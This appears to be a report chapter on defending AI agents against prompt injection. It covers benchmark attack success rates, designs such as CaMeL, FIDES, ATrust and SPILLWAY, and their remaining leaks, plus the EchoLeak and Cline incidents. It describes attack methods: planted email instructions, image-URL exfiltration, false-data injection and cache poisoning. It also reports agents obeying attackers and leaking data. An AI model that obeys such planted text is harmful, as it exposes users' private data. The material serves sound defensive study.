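Gray Swan turned the successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark that developers now use in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a single attack attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time, and that at least one of up to 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Anthropic's November upgrade to the model. The July results below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

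| Model | Date of results | Success in one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Not given | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | Not given | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both have worse results in September than in July, mainly because the test became harder. Between Anthropic's two cards, the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. A buyer should compare models only on the same version. Even then, the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic switched off its protections specific to prompt injection, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

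The success rate also depends on the kind of agent. None of the attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded when it used tools, as the shop's assistant does, but 4.1% succeeded within 15 attempts when it operated a computer through the screen. In the earlier competition, tool use was the most vulnerable setting overall, with 4.82% of attempts succeeding.

The benchmark replays attacks that worked on other models. For a harder test, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts at each scenario. The table gives the results for models that reason before they answer. It leaves out the July runs labelled "without thinking" because Gray Swan later found that the newest models had been thinking during those runs.

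| Model and test | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker (September) | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker (September) | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, earlier attacker (September) | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
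| Opus 5, coding, earlier attacker (September) | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding, earlier attacker (July) | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, computer use (September) | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Opus 5, computer use (September) | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, computer use (July) | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

Opus 5's apparently excellent coding result in July came against an attacker that Gray Swan had tuned on earlier Claude models and did not adapt to Opus 5. This favoured the model, although the attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios. In September Gray Swan used a version of the attacker that it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and the share of successful attempts without probes rose to 90.93%. Anthropic had cautioned in July that a model can do well against established attacks and still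 be vulnerable to new ones.

Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, since real attackers don't usually get to practise on the exact system they will attack. This argument is reasonable for a company's private coding agent but weaker for the shop, because the shop's assistant replies to anyone who emails it and so gives an attacker some feedback.

A different safeguard accounts for the rise from 0.56% to 2.68% with the earlier attacker. In September, Anthropic tested its models with a filter that sends requests resembling hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the coding requests meant for Opus 5 and 95% of those meant for Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Claude Sonnet 5, which answered all of its own requests, scored almost the same as in July. The filter against hacking requests had therefore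 made the system more vulnerable to planted instructions, which a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed.

In coding, the probes cut successful attempts against Opus 5 about fivefold with the stronger attacker. They reduced the rate for Sonnet 5 only from 19.47% to 15.76%. In the September computer-use tests, they cut Sonnet 5's rate from 2.25% to 1.46% but did not change the results in the table for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, which had very few successful attacks left to catch. Anthropic gets better results when it pairs the probes with a check on outgoing actions, as in a browser test where no attack on Opus 5 succeeded.

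Even with probes, the stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in all 40 coding scenarios. It had 200 attempts at each scenario, and 18.21% of its attempts succeeded.

### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. For Opus 5 in July, p was 0.2% and k was 15, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. Anthropic reported 2.0%.

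Rounding explains only part of the gap. A reported 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would give between 2.2% and 3.7% after 15 attempts, still above 2.0%.

The rest probably comes from differences between scenarios. The 0.2% is an average over 28 scenarios, and it would be the same if 27 never failed and the other failed in 5.6% of attempts. Fifteen attempts would then break the weak scenario with a probability of 1 − 0.944^15, or about 58%, and would never break the others. Averaged over all 28, that is 2.1%, very close to the reported figure. The formula gives too high a result because it assumes equal risk in every scenario, whereas in practice many successful attempts hit a scenario that an earlier attempt has already broken.

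The same thing happens in other tests. The figures below for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark, July | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
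| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark, July | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, another Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, another Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The overestimate is especially clear for Opus 4.5. The formula is fairly close at 10 attempts, but at 100 it predicts near-certain success, while the reported rate is 63%. A team with only the one-attempt figure can use the formula as a rough ceiling for the average across similar scenarios.

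The team can't tell from a published average of 28 assistants how vulnerable the shop's own assistant is. If its set-up resembles the weak scenario in the example, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 12 emails, but if it resembles the others, the attacker could send hundreds without success. The team therefore needs to test its own assistant, with its own tools and mail. Even if the assistant resists a fixed set of attacks, adaptive attacks could still succeed.

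The number of attempts also matters. If each malicious email had a 0.2% chance of working, 1,000 of them would give about an 86% chance of at least one success, whether one stranger sent them all or a thousand people sent one each. The shop could limit how many emails it accepts from each sender, but that would do little against someone with many addresses.

If a control cuts a small success rate to a fifth, a single attacker has to send about five times as many emails for the same chance of success. The extra emails give staff more chances to notice the attack, provided somebody reviews what the detector flags.

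## Keeping untrusted content away from planning

No model reliably ignores planted instructions, so several groups have designed agents that limit the damage when a model obeys one. These agents fix their plan, or the rules for their actions, before they read anything an outsider wrote. A customer's email can then supply an order number or a date, but it can't add a step such as a search for other customers' orders.

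Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to reliably guarantee this, so they describe six patterns for agents with narrower jobs.

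| Pattern | How it works | Example in the shop | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A question about passwords gets a link to the settings page | Affect the choice, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before any tool returns data | Read a complaint, then mail a summary to the manager | Change the summary |
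| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns a restricted answer | For each complaint, answer whether it reports a breakage, then count the answers | Get its own complaint miscounted |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads outsiders' text | Show staff a summary that the planner never sees | Change the summary |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Handle a whole refund | Change the values that the program handles |
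| Context minimisation | The program deletes text from the context once it has served its purpose | Turn a customer's question into a database query, then answer without the question in view | Affect the query |

The plan-then-execute pattern fixes an agent's actions in advance but can leave much of their content exposed to injection. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to the boss. If the assistant fixes both steps, reading the calendar and sending the message, before it opens the calendar, text planted in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can rewrite the message the boss receives.

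### Willison's two-model design

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduces a design with two models. The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, has the tools and takes requests from the user, but never sees untrusted text. The reader, which he calls the quarantined model, sees that text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them.

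Suppose a staff member asks for a summary of the latest complaint:

1. The controller gives the request to the planner.
2. The planner asks the controller to fetch the complaint and store it as VAR1.
3. The controller does so without showing the planner the text.
4. The planner asks for a summary of VAR1.
5. The controller gives the complaint to the reader and stores the summary as VAR2.
6. The planner asks the controller to show VAR2 to the staff member.

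The planner works only with the names VAR1 and VAR2. If the complaint asks for other customers' records, the reader may follow that instruction, but it has no tool to search with, and the planner never receives the request. The reader's answer may go to the planner only if software can check it first, for example when the answer must be one of a few fixed categories.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated and the assistant less pleasant to use, and a single bug that passes untrusted text to the planner would defeat it.

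Researchers at Google DeepMind later described an attack that works without a software bug. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and some meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planner never reads the notes, so it has to get the address from the reader. Text planted in the notes can make the reader return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then carries out its plan as written and sends the document to the attacker.

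In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used the proof checker Isabelle to prove a version of this result. Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if it reveals nothing to an attacker that the reference agent wouldn't. The two-model design fails this test when the reader model drafts a reply from a stranger's email and the user's private notes. Text planted in the email can make the reader model quote the notes in the reply, which the planner sends without seeing.

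### CaMeL

DeepMind's response to the flaw was CaMeL, which Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The planner receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Some lines of the program call tools, and others send questions to a reader that has no tools. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against a policy, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

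In Bob's case, the address came from the notes, so its label marks it as untrusted. A policy allowing mail only to trusted addresses would stop the document from being sent without the user's approval.

Labels have to survive processing, or an attacker could get rid of one by having the reader rephrase the text. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, which presents Microsoft's FIDES, give the general rule:

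label(result) = label(x₁) ⊔ label(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

The values x₁ to xₙ are everything that went into the result, and ⊔, called a join, combines their labels into the least restrictive one that respects them all. With only the labels "trusted" and "untrusted", this is the rule from the shop's data-flow diagram, that a result is only as trusted as its least trusted input. A more detailed label can list everyone who could have written a value and everyone who may read it:

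writers(result) = writers(x₁) ∪ … ∪ writers(xₙ)

readers(result) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

Suppose customer A writes a complaint that A and the staff may read, and the assistant fetches an order that only customer B and the staff may read. A reply based on both has A, B and the shop among its possible writers, but only the staff may read it, so the mail tool can't send it to A. If the order had been A's own, the tool could send the reply.

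In the diagram, the rule had to apply to the whole context at once. CaMeL can label each value separately because the planner's context never contains the complaint.

### The kettle complaint in CaMeL

When a staff member asks the assistant to deal with complaint 118, about a cracked kettle, the planner might write this program before anything opens the mail:

```
mail    = read_mail(118)
number  = ask_reader("Which order is this about?", mail, OrderNumber)
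order   = find_order(number)
page    = open_tracking(order.parcel)
damaged = ask_reader("Did the driver report damage?", page, YesNo)
if damaged:
    refund(order, order.price)
    send_mail(mail.sender, "We have refunded your order.")
```

The shop also needs a policy for each tool:

- Reading mail and finding an order are always allowed.
- The web tool may open only the courier's tracking pages.
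- A refund may go ahead only if the address on the order matches the sender of the mail, and may not exceed the price paid.
- Mail may go only to someone who may read everything in it.

The refund rule has to be this specific because labels spread from one piece of data to another. The order number came from the customer's email and determined which record the database returned, so the customer counts as a possible writer of everything in that record, including the price. A simpler rule that refunds need trusted arguments would therefore block every legitimate refund.

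If the complaint also contains a planted request for other customers' records, the program has no step that could carry it out. The reader can only return an order number, so the worst it can do is return the number of somebody else's order. The interpreter would fetch that order and might open its tracking page, but the refund would fail because the addresses don't match. If the program also put the order's details in its reply, the mail tool would not send them.

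The plan is also rigid. If the customer attached a photograph of the crack but the driver reported nothing, this program ends without a refund. The assistant that handled the same complaint in an ordinary loop could have looked at the photograph and revised its plan. With CaMeL, either the planner has to anticipate the photograph or the staff member has to make a second request.

### FIDES

FIDES keeps the ordinary loop, in which the planner picks one tool call at a time. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the planner's context. It shows the planner any field that wouldn't make the context less trusted or more confidential, and hides the rest in variables. In the shop, the planner could see an order's date and price but not the delivery note the customer typed.

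The planner can use a hidden value in three ways. It can pass the value to a tool without seeing it, or ask a reader model that has no tools about it, much as in Willison's design. It can also open the variable that holds the value, but then the planner's whole context takes on the variable's label.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. A consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read the data. A developer can relax the first policy for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message.

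Many tasks require the planner to learn something from untrusted text before it can choose its next step. For these tasks, FIDES can restrict the reader's answer to a type, such as yes or no, and record the type in the label. A policy may then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer, on the grounds that one bit is too little to contain an instruction. That is a reasonable argument against planted instructions, but the answer can still do harm. In the shop, for example, the yes-or-no answer to whether the driver reported damage is worth £40 to the customer.

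### Results on AgentDojo

CaMeL and FIDES were both tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents in an office suite, a bank, a travel service and the chat program Slack. *AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases, each combining a task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the benchmark plants text where outsiders' text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks whether it took actions such as sending a message or moving money, so the score doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

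The benchmark's paper describes its attacks as relatively simple. Their simplicity matters less for a design whose rules don't depend on an attack's wording than for a detector.

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either, so the advantage of FIDES lies in how many legitimate tasks survive the checks:

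| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Tasks whose steps depend on data the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The paper's main claim is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, which is an ordinary agent under the same checks. An agent with no checks completes an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings, while FIDES completes 50%. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, recovered some of this loss. FIDES then completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points.

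The policies are meant to stop some of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES cannot distinguish from an attack. A shop that wanted its assistant to follow instructions in suppliers' documents would have the same problem.

CaMeL has a similar drawback. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested it on the banking tasks and found that it completed half as many with its policy checks on. The paper also introduced an agent whose label checks are always on. This agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

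*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) compares CaMeL with its own defence on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of 60 longer tasks in shopping, daily life and software development. Web pages and messages in AgentDyn often contain instructions the agent must follow to finish its task. Each cell below gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, then the share of attack cases that succeeded.

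| Benchmark and model | No defence | CaMeL | ATrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 66.6% / 44.3% | 32.2% / 0% | 61.0% / 1.5% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 70.9% / 46.7% | 33.9% / 0% | 79.1% / 1.2% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-Coder | 73.0% / 51.2% | 52.0% / 0.5% | 71.8% / 1.9% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% / 50.2% | 0% / 0% | 43.3% / 3.6% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53.3% / 37.8% | 0% / 0% | 63.3% / 4.4% |
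| AgentDyn, Qwen3-Coder | 18.3% / 14.6% | 0% / 0% | 53.3% / 4.5% |

CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks with these models. Kimi K2.5, a newer model, completed 71.7% of the tasks without a defence and none with CaMeL. The makers of a rival system produced these figures, and they may not have set CaMeL up as its designers would. Still, a very poor result is to be expected, because an agent with a fixed plan can't follow an instruction that its planner isn't allowed to see.

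CaMeL needs changes when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that a few attacks succeeded in tests where each agent had its own copy of CaMeL. In every such case, one agent had put untrusted data into a request to another agent, whose planner treated the request as trusted. A version that sent the data through a separate channel stopped all the attacks in the test, but it also restricted what the agents could tell each other, so some legitimate tasks failed.

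### ATrust

Zhang and Lu's defence, ATrust, lets the planner use outsiders' text, but only the parts that a small model selects as relevant. The trusted information starts as just the user's request. After each tool call, the small model splits the result into segments, marks each as related or unrelated to the task, and adds a condensed version of the related ones to the trusted information. It then uses all the trusted information to judge the next result. In the kettle case, the order number and the description of the crack should get through, but a request for other customers' records should not.

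On AgentDyn, ATrust cut the attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini from 50.19% to 3.61%. The rate was 14.04% when Zhang and Lu stopped ATrust from adding to the trusted information, so that it judged everything against the original request alone. In tests with GPT-4o, ATrust used 9–16% more tokens than an undefended agent.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and its high attack success rate without a defence exaggerates what a shop would gain from adding one today. Only 11.65% of the attacks succeeded against the more recent Kimi K2.5 when it had no defence.

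ATrust offers no guarantee, because a model that reads the attacker's text decides what to trust. When Zhang and Lu used an automated method to optimise the attacks, the success rate rose to 8.26%. Adding a sentence that vouched for the planted text raised it to 12.11%. Relevance is also a poor test for some attacks on the shop, because a dishonest customer's request to send the refund to a different card is relevant to a complaint about a kettle.

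### SPILLWAY

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) fixes a rule about where actions may go instead of fixing the plan. Many tools return data in typed fields, so a program can tell an email's sender from its body. Attackers can usually write anything in the body but have less control over the other fields. SPILLWAY keeps a list of the addresses and accounts that tools have returned in such fields. Before the agent sends anything, ordinary software checks that the user named the recipient or that the recipient is on the list. The software still refuses a listed recipient if the user didn't name it and the same address also appears in free text.

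This check would also stop some legitimate actions, such as sending a report to an address in the meeting notes. Fixed rules allow some of these actions, and a separate model may approve others. SPILLWAY also deletes text that looks like an instruction before the agent reads it. The separate model can never approve an address from the deleted text.

In tests with three models in AgentDojo's four settings, no standard attack made an agent using SPILLWAY send anything to an attacker's address or account, compared with 30.5% of attacks on undefended agents. When there was no attack, agents completed 52.2% of tasks with SPILLWAY and 54.0% without a defence. In timed runs with the smallest model, SPILLWAY added less than half a second per task, while MELON, the detector that runs the agent twice, added about five to eight seconds.

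The tests used GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. SPILLWAY's deletion rules also include the markers that surround AgentDojo's standard attack, which gives it an advantage on this benchmark. But the address check doesn't depend on those rules, and it stopped every attack in a separate run without them on the smallest model. Lim and colleagues replayed attacks that others had optimised, and up to 1.4% succeeded, but nobody adapted an attack to SPILLWAY.

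The rule leaves a large gap for the shop. A stranger who emails a complaint appears in the sender field, so SPILLWAY allows a reply to that stranger. It doesn't check whether the reply contains another customer's address, so the shop would also need reader labels.

### What each design guarantees

The guarantees are narrower than "the agent is safe from prompt injection", and each depends on conditions that the developer has to maintain.

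| Design | What outsiders' text can't do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | Add a tool call or choose a different one | The controller never shows the planner the reader's free text |
| CaMeL | Add a tool call, or get a value into a call that the policy forbids | The labels and policies are right |
| FIDES | Cause a consequential call, or have private data copied to someone who may not read it | The labels and policies are right, and relaxed rules count as intended |
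| SPILLWAY | Get its main check to accept an address that the attacker wrote only in free text | Developers have declared the typed fields, and attackers can't write to them |
| ATrust | No guarantee | None |

A mathematical argument supports FIDES's protection of private data. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and CaMeL's designers called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work.

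### False values in permitted calls

When a policy allows untrusted text in an argument, an attacker can still choose the text. If the shop lets the reader draft replies, a planted passage could make the reader promise a customer free repairs for life, even though the plan, the recipient and the labels would all be correct.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* describes attacks that plant false data in what an agent reads. The planted text imitates the boundaries between fields, so the model treats part of one message's body as a second message, apparently from another sender, while the software still processes it all as the body of the first. Imperfect imitations also work, because a model doesn't apply the format's rules as strictly as a conventional program does. Against existing agent defences, planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests, but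 false data succeeded in up to 50%.

CaMeL can resist this attack if its program takes the sender directly from the mail server's field, as the kettle program does. If the planner instead uses the reader to identify the sender, the reader's output could be wrong. CaMeL would still label that output untrusted, so the outcome would depend on the policy. According to Lim and colleagues, false data defeated the defences they studied, with CaMeL's strict policy as the main exception.

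Misleading text shown to the user raises similar problems. The reader model in Willison's design can write a summary that persuades a staff member to paste private data into a website. Neither a fixed plan nor a tool policy would prevent that. When Costa and colleagues counted successful attacks on FIDES, they left out some that only changed the wording of a message.

In its designers' tests, FIDES also treated replies to the user as harmless and checked only tool calls. With that setup, a reply drafted from a complaint and an order record could still leak the shop's data through an image that the window loads. Costa and colleagues say developers can extend the checks to replies where necessary. The shop would have to do so or stop the window from loading such images.

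### Writing the policies and labels

The kettle complaint needed four policies, and the refund rule took some thought. Somebody has to write such rules for every tool and revise them when the tools change. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden and states plainly that prompt injection is not solved. It also warns that users who have to approve many actions can tire and start to approve everything. Willison, after two decades of work involving application security, is "deeply nervous" about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

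A tired developer may also write a policy that is too broad. If the shop allowed mail to any address that appears in its inbox, that would include every stranger who had ever written to it.

Labels can also be wrong. Labelling was easier in the FIDES tests than it would be in practice, because Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted only if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A real team doesn't know in advance where the attacks will be, so it may mark too many fields as untrusted and lose more tasks than FIDES did, or it may miss an untrusted field, as the shop's team did with the delivery note. Labels based on an email's sender also require the mail server to authenticate that sender.

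Costa and colleagues suggest giving unlabelled data a default label and upgrading a document's label once the document passes a detector. They warn that this can weaken the guarantee, which would then be only as good as the detector.

The designs also add delay. FIDES sends its reader one question at a time, and each question requires another model call. Its designers haven't tried to make it faster, but they suggest sending several questions together. CaMeL's designers point out that reading is an easier task than planning, so a smaller and cheaper model could do it, perhaps on the user's own computer.

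### Side channels

An agent's choice of action can reveal private information even when the agent doesn't copy any of it. Suppose the shop's program has the reader answer a question about a complaint and some private notes, then sends the customer one of two standard messages depending on the answer. Both messages are public, so both pass a check on their contents. But planted text can make the reader's answer depend on the notes, and the customer then learns something about the notes from which message arrives. Dongol proved that this leak exists in a simplified model of CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close the leak by labelling values according to the conditions that led to them, but the proof doesn't cover that mode.

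Garby and colleagues found a subtler case that CaMeL's tracking misses. A program starts with two public values, both true. If a customer's balance is high, it sets the first to false. If the first is still true, it sets the second to false. The second value therefore stays true only when the balance is high. In that case the program skips the line that changes the second value, so CaMeL doesn't update that value's label and still treats it as public. An attacker would have trouble exploiting this, because the planner writes the program without access to outsiders' text and is unlikely to produce such code by accident.

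CaMeL also retries a program after a policy blocks it, and its label tracking does not cover the retry code. Whether an attempt was blocked can reveal one bit of private data, so an attacker who could trigger many retries could extract a whole secret.

FIDES deliberately does not block such indirect leaks or leaks through timing. Its designers argue that blocking the indirect ones would essentially mean banning the agent, once it has read private data, from making any call an outsider could observe. For the shop, that would rule out replying to a customer after looking up the order.

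Refusals can also leak data. In Dongol's model, the two-model design with labels is secure if an attacker sees only which tool the software refused to run, but not if the attacker also sees the contents of the refused call. The shop can therefore tell a customer that it couldn't send a reply, but an automatic error message that quotes the blocked reply would reveal the data the policy was meant to protect.

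## Limiting what tools can do and where data can go

The shop can also leave the planner as it is and restrict what the tools can do and where they can send data. Ordinary software enforces most of these limits, so they still apply after a customer's email has misled the model. They suit an assistant that has to read a complaint before deciding what to do, a case that fixed-plan designs handle badly.

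### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), recalls an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and could name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and Tymshare kept its billing records. One customer gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it with debugging notes.

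The operating system had correctly found that the compiler had permission to write there. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the customer, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own legitimate authority at the request of someone who lacks that authority.

When the shop's assistant calls the order search, it is in the same position as the compiler. The search tool checks only that the request comes from the assistant, which is allowed to look up any order. It doesn't check whose text prompted the request. The compiler at least received the customer's input in one place, the file name, whereas the assistant could take an order number or a recipient from anywhere in its context.

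Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and grant permission to use it. The customer would hand over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A customer who had no capability for the billing file could not get the compiler to write to it.

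When a staff member opens complaint 118, the shop could similarly have ordinary software find the sender's orders and give the assistant handles to those alone. The search and refund tools would accept only handles, and the assistant would have none to use for a planted request for somebody else's record. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) formally defines what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. It relates that definition to information-flow integrity, which label-based policies such as those in CaMeL and FIDES also address.

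### EchoLeak from entry to repair

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a modern confused deputy. The researchers' own disclosure, by Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, compares the attacker's email to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged one to reach protected data. The attack crossed four boundaries:

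1. **Entry.** The attacker only had to email an employee. Microsoft ran a classifier meant to keep planted instructions away from the model, but the email read like directions to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through.
2. **Retrieval.** Copilot answers questions by searching the employee's mail, files and chats. The researchers wrote an email that would match questions on many workplace subjects, so the employee didn't have to ask about the email itself.
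3. **Reading private data.** The email entered the same context as the company's own material and asked for sensitive details from it. No control stopped an outsider's text from drawing on insiders' data, which Ravia calls an "LLM Scope Violation".
4. **Exit.** The data left in the address of an image in Copilot's reply. A filter removed outside links from replies but did not recognise every way of writing one. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch other addresses on request and so relayed the data.

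*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft was told of the flaw in January 2025 and fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. exploitDog's copy of the advisory, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), states that Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw, that customers did not need to act and that nobody had exploited it. Customers could have done little anyway, since Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

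Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both records classify it as needing no user interaction, which makes the attack look slightly easier than it was, because the employee had to ask Copilot something.

The repair closed this path, but similar ones keep appearing. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison (2025) called the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one of the earlier cases, a February 2024 flaw in Copilot itself that leaked data through a link the employee had to click. Microsoft fixed it that July.

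In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another Copilot vulnerability, SearchLeak. The Next Web reported that one click on a genuine microsoft.com link could have exposed an employee's mail, calendar and files. Microsoft says in *CVE-2026-42824* that it has fully mitigated this one too. After each repair, Copilot still had to read private data and display replies, so researchers could look for another route between the two.

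### The Cline release of February 2026

An attack on a coding agent can do harm without stealing anyone's files. The company behind Cline, an open-source coding agent, manages its code on GitHub. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company set up an AI agent on 21 December 2025 to sort incoming bug reports. The agent could run shell commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could file a report for it to read.

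The agent's permissions let it read the code but not change it, and write only to the bug reports. However, it shared a cache with the nightly job that built and published new versions. The cache stored files to save time on later jobs. An attacker who got the agent to run commands could plant files there, and the nightly job would then load them while it held Cline's publishing credentials. A team that reviewed only the agent's permissions would miss this path, but would see it in a data-flow diagram that included the cache as a data store.

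*Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) describes the flaw, which security researcher Adnan Khan reported on 1 January. He got no reply to several messages and published on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, but when it replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one active.

On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. The version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to the account relayed in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline says nobody took user data and OpenClaw is legitimate software, but Cline's users had not agreed to install a second agent with full access to their machines.

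Prompt injection is the most likely cause, though LWN's headline presents it as proven. Khan also found signs of tampering with the cache and could not establish how the intruder got in. Khan did show that prompt injection worked in a copy of the project, where the agent followed planted instructions in every test. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate of any model in the Gray Swan competition, so the model's good average score gave this agent little protection.

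### Permissions and read-only access

Cline has since decided that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. Its releases also no longer depend on long-lived tokens.

In the shop, the most useful narrow permission is an order search that returns only the orders of the customer whose complaint is open. This closes the leaf for querying other customers' records in the order database, which stops all twelve attacks in the tree. It does not prevent refund fraud. Staff could also no longer ask the assistant to apologise to everyone whose parcel is late, unless the shop granted wider access for that task in a run that opens no outside text.

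The search has to identify the customer from the mail server's record of the sender, because the restriction would have no effect if the assistant could supply any email address.

A short-lived permission expires when the task ends or soon after, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential. At Cline, the exposed token still worked eight days after the company thought it had replaced everything. Expiry does not stop an attack that finishes within the task, as EchoLeak did in a single reply.

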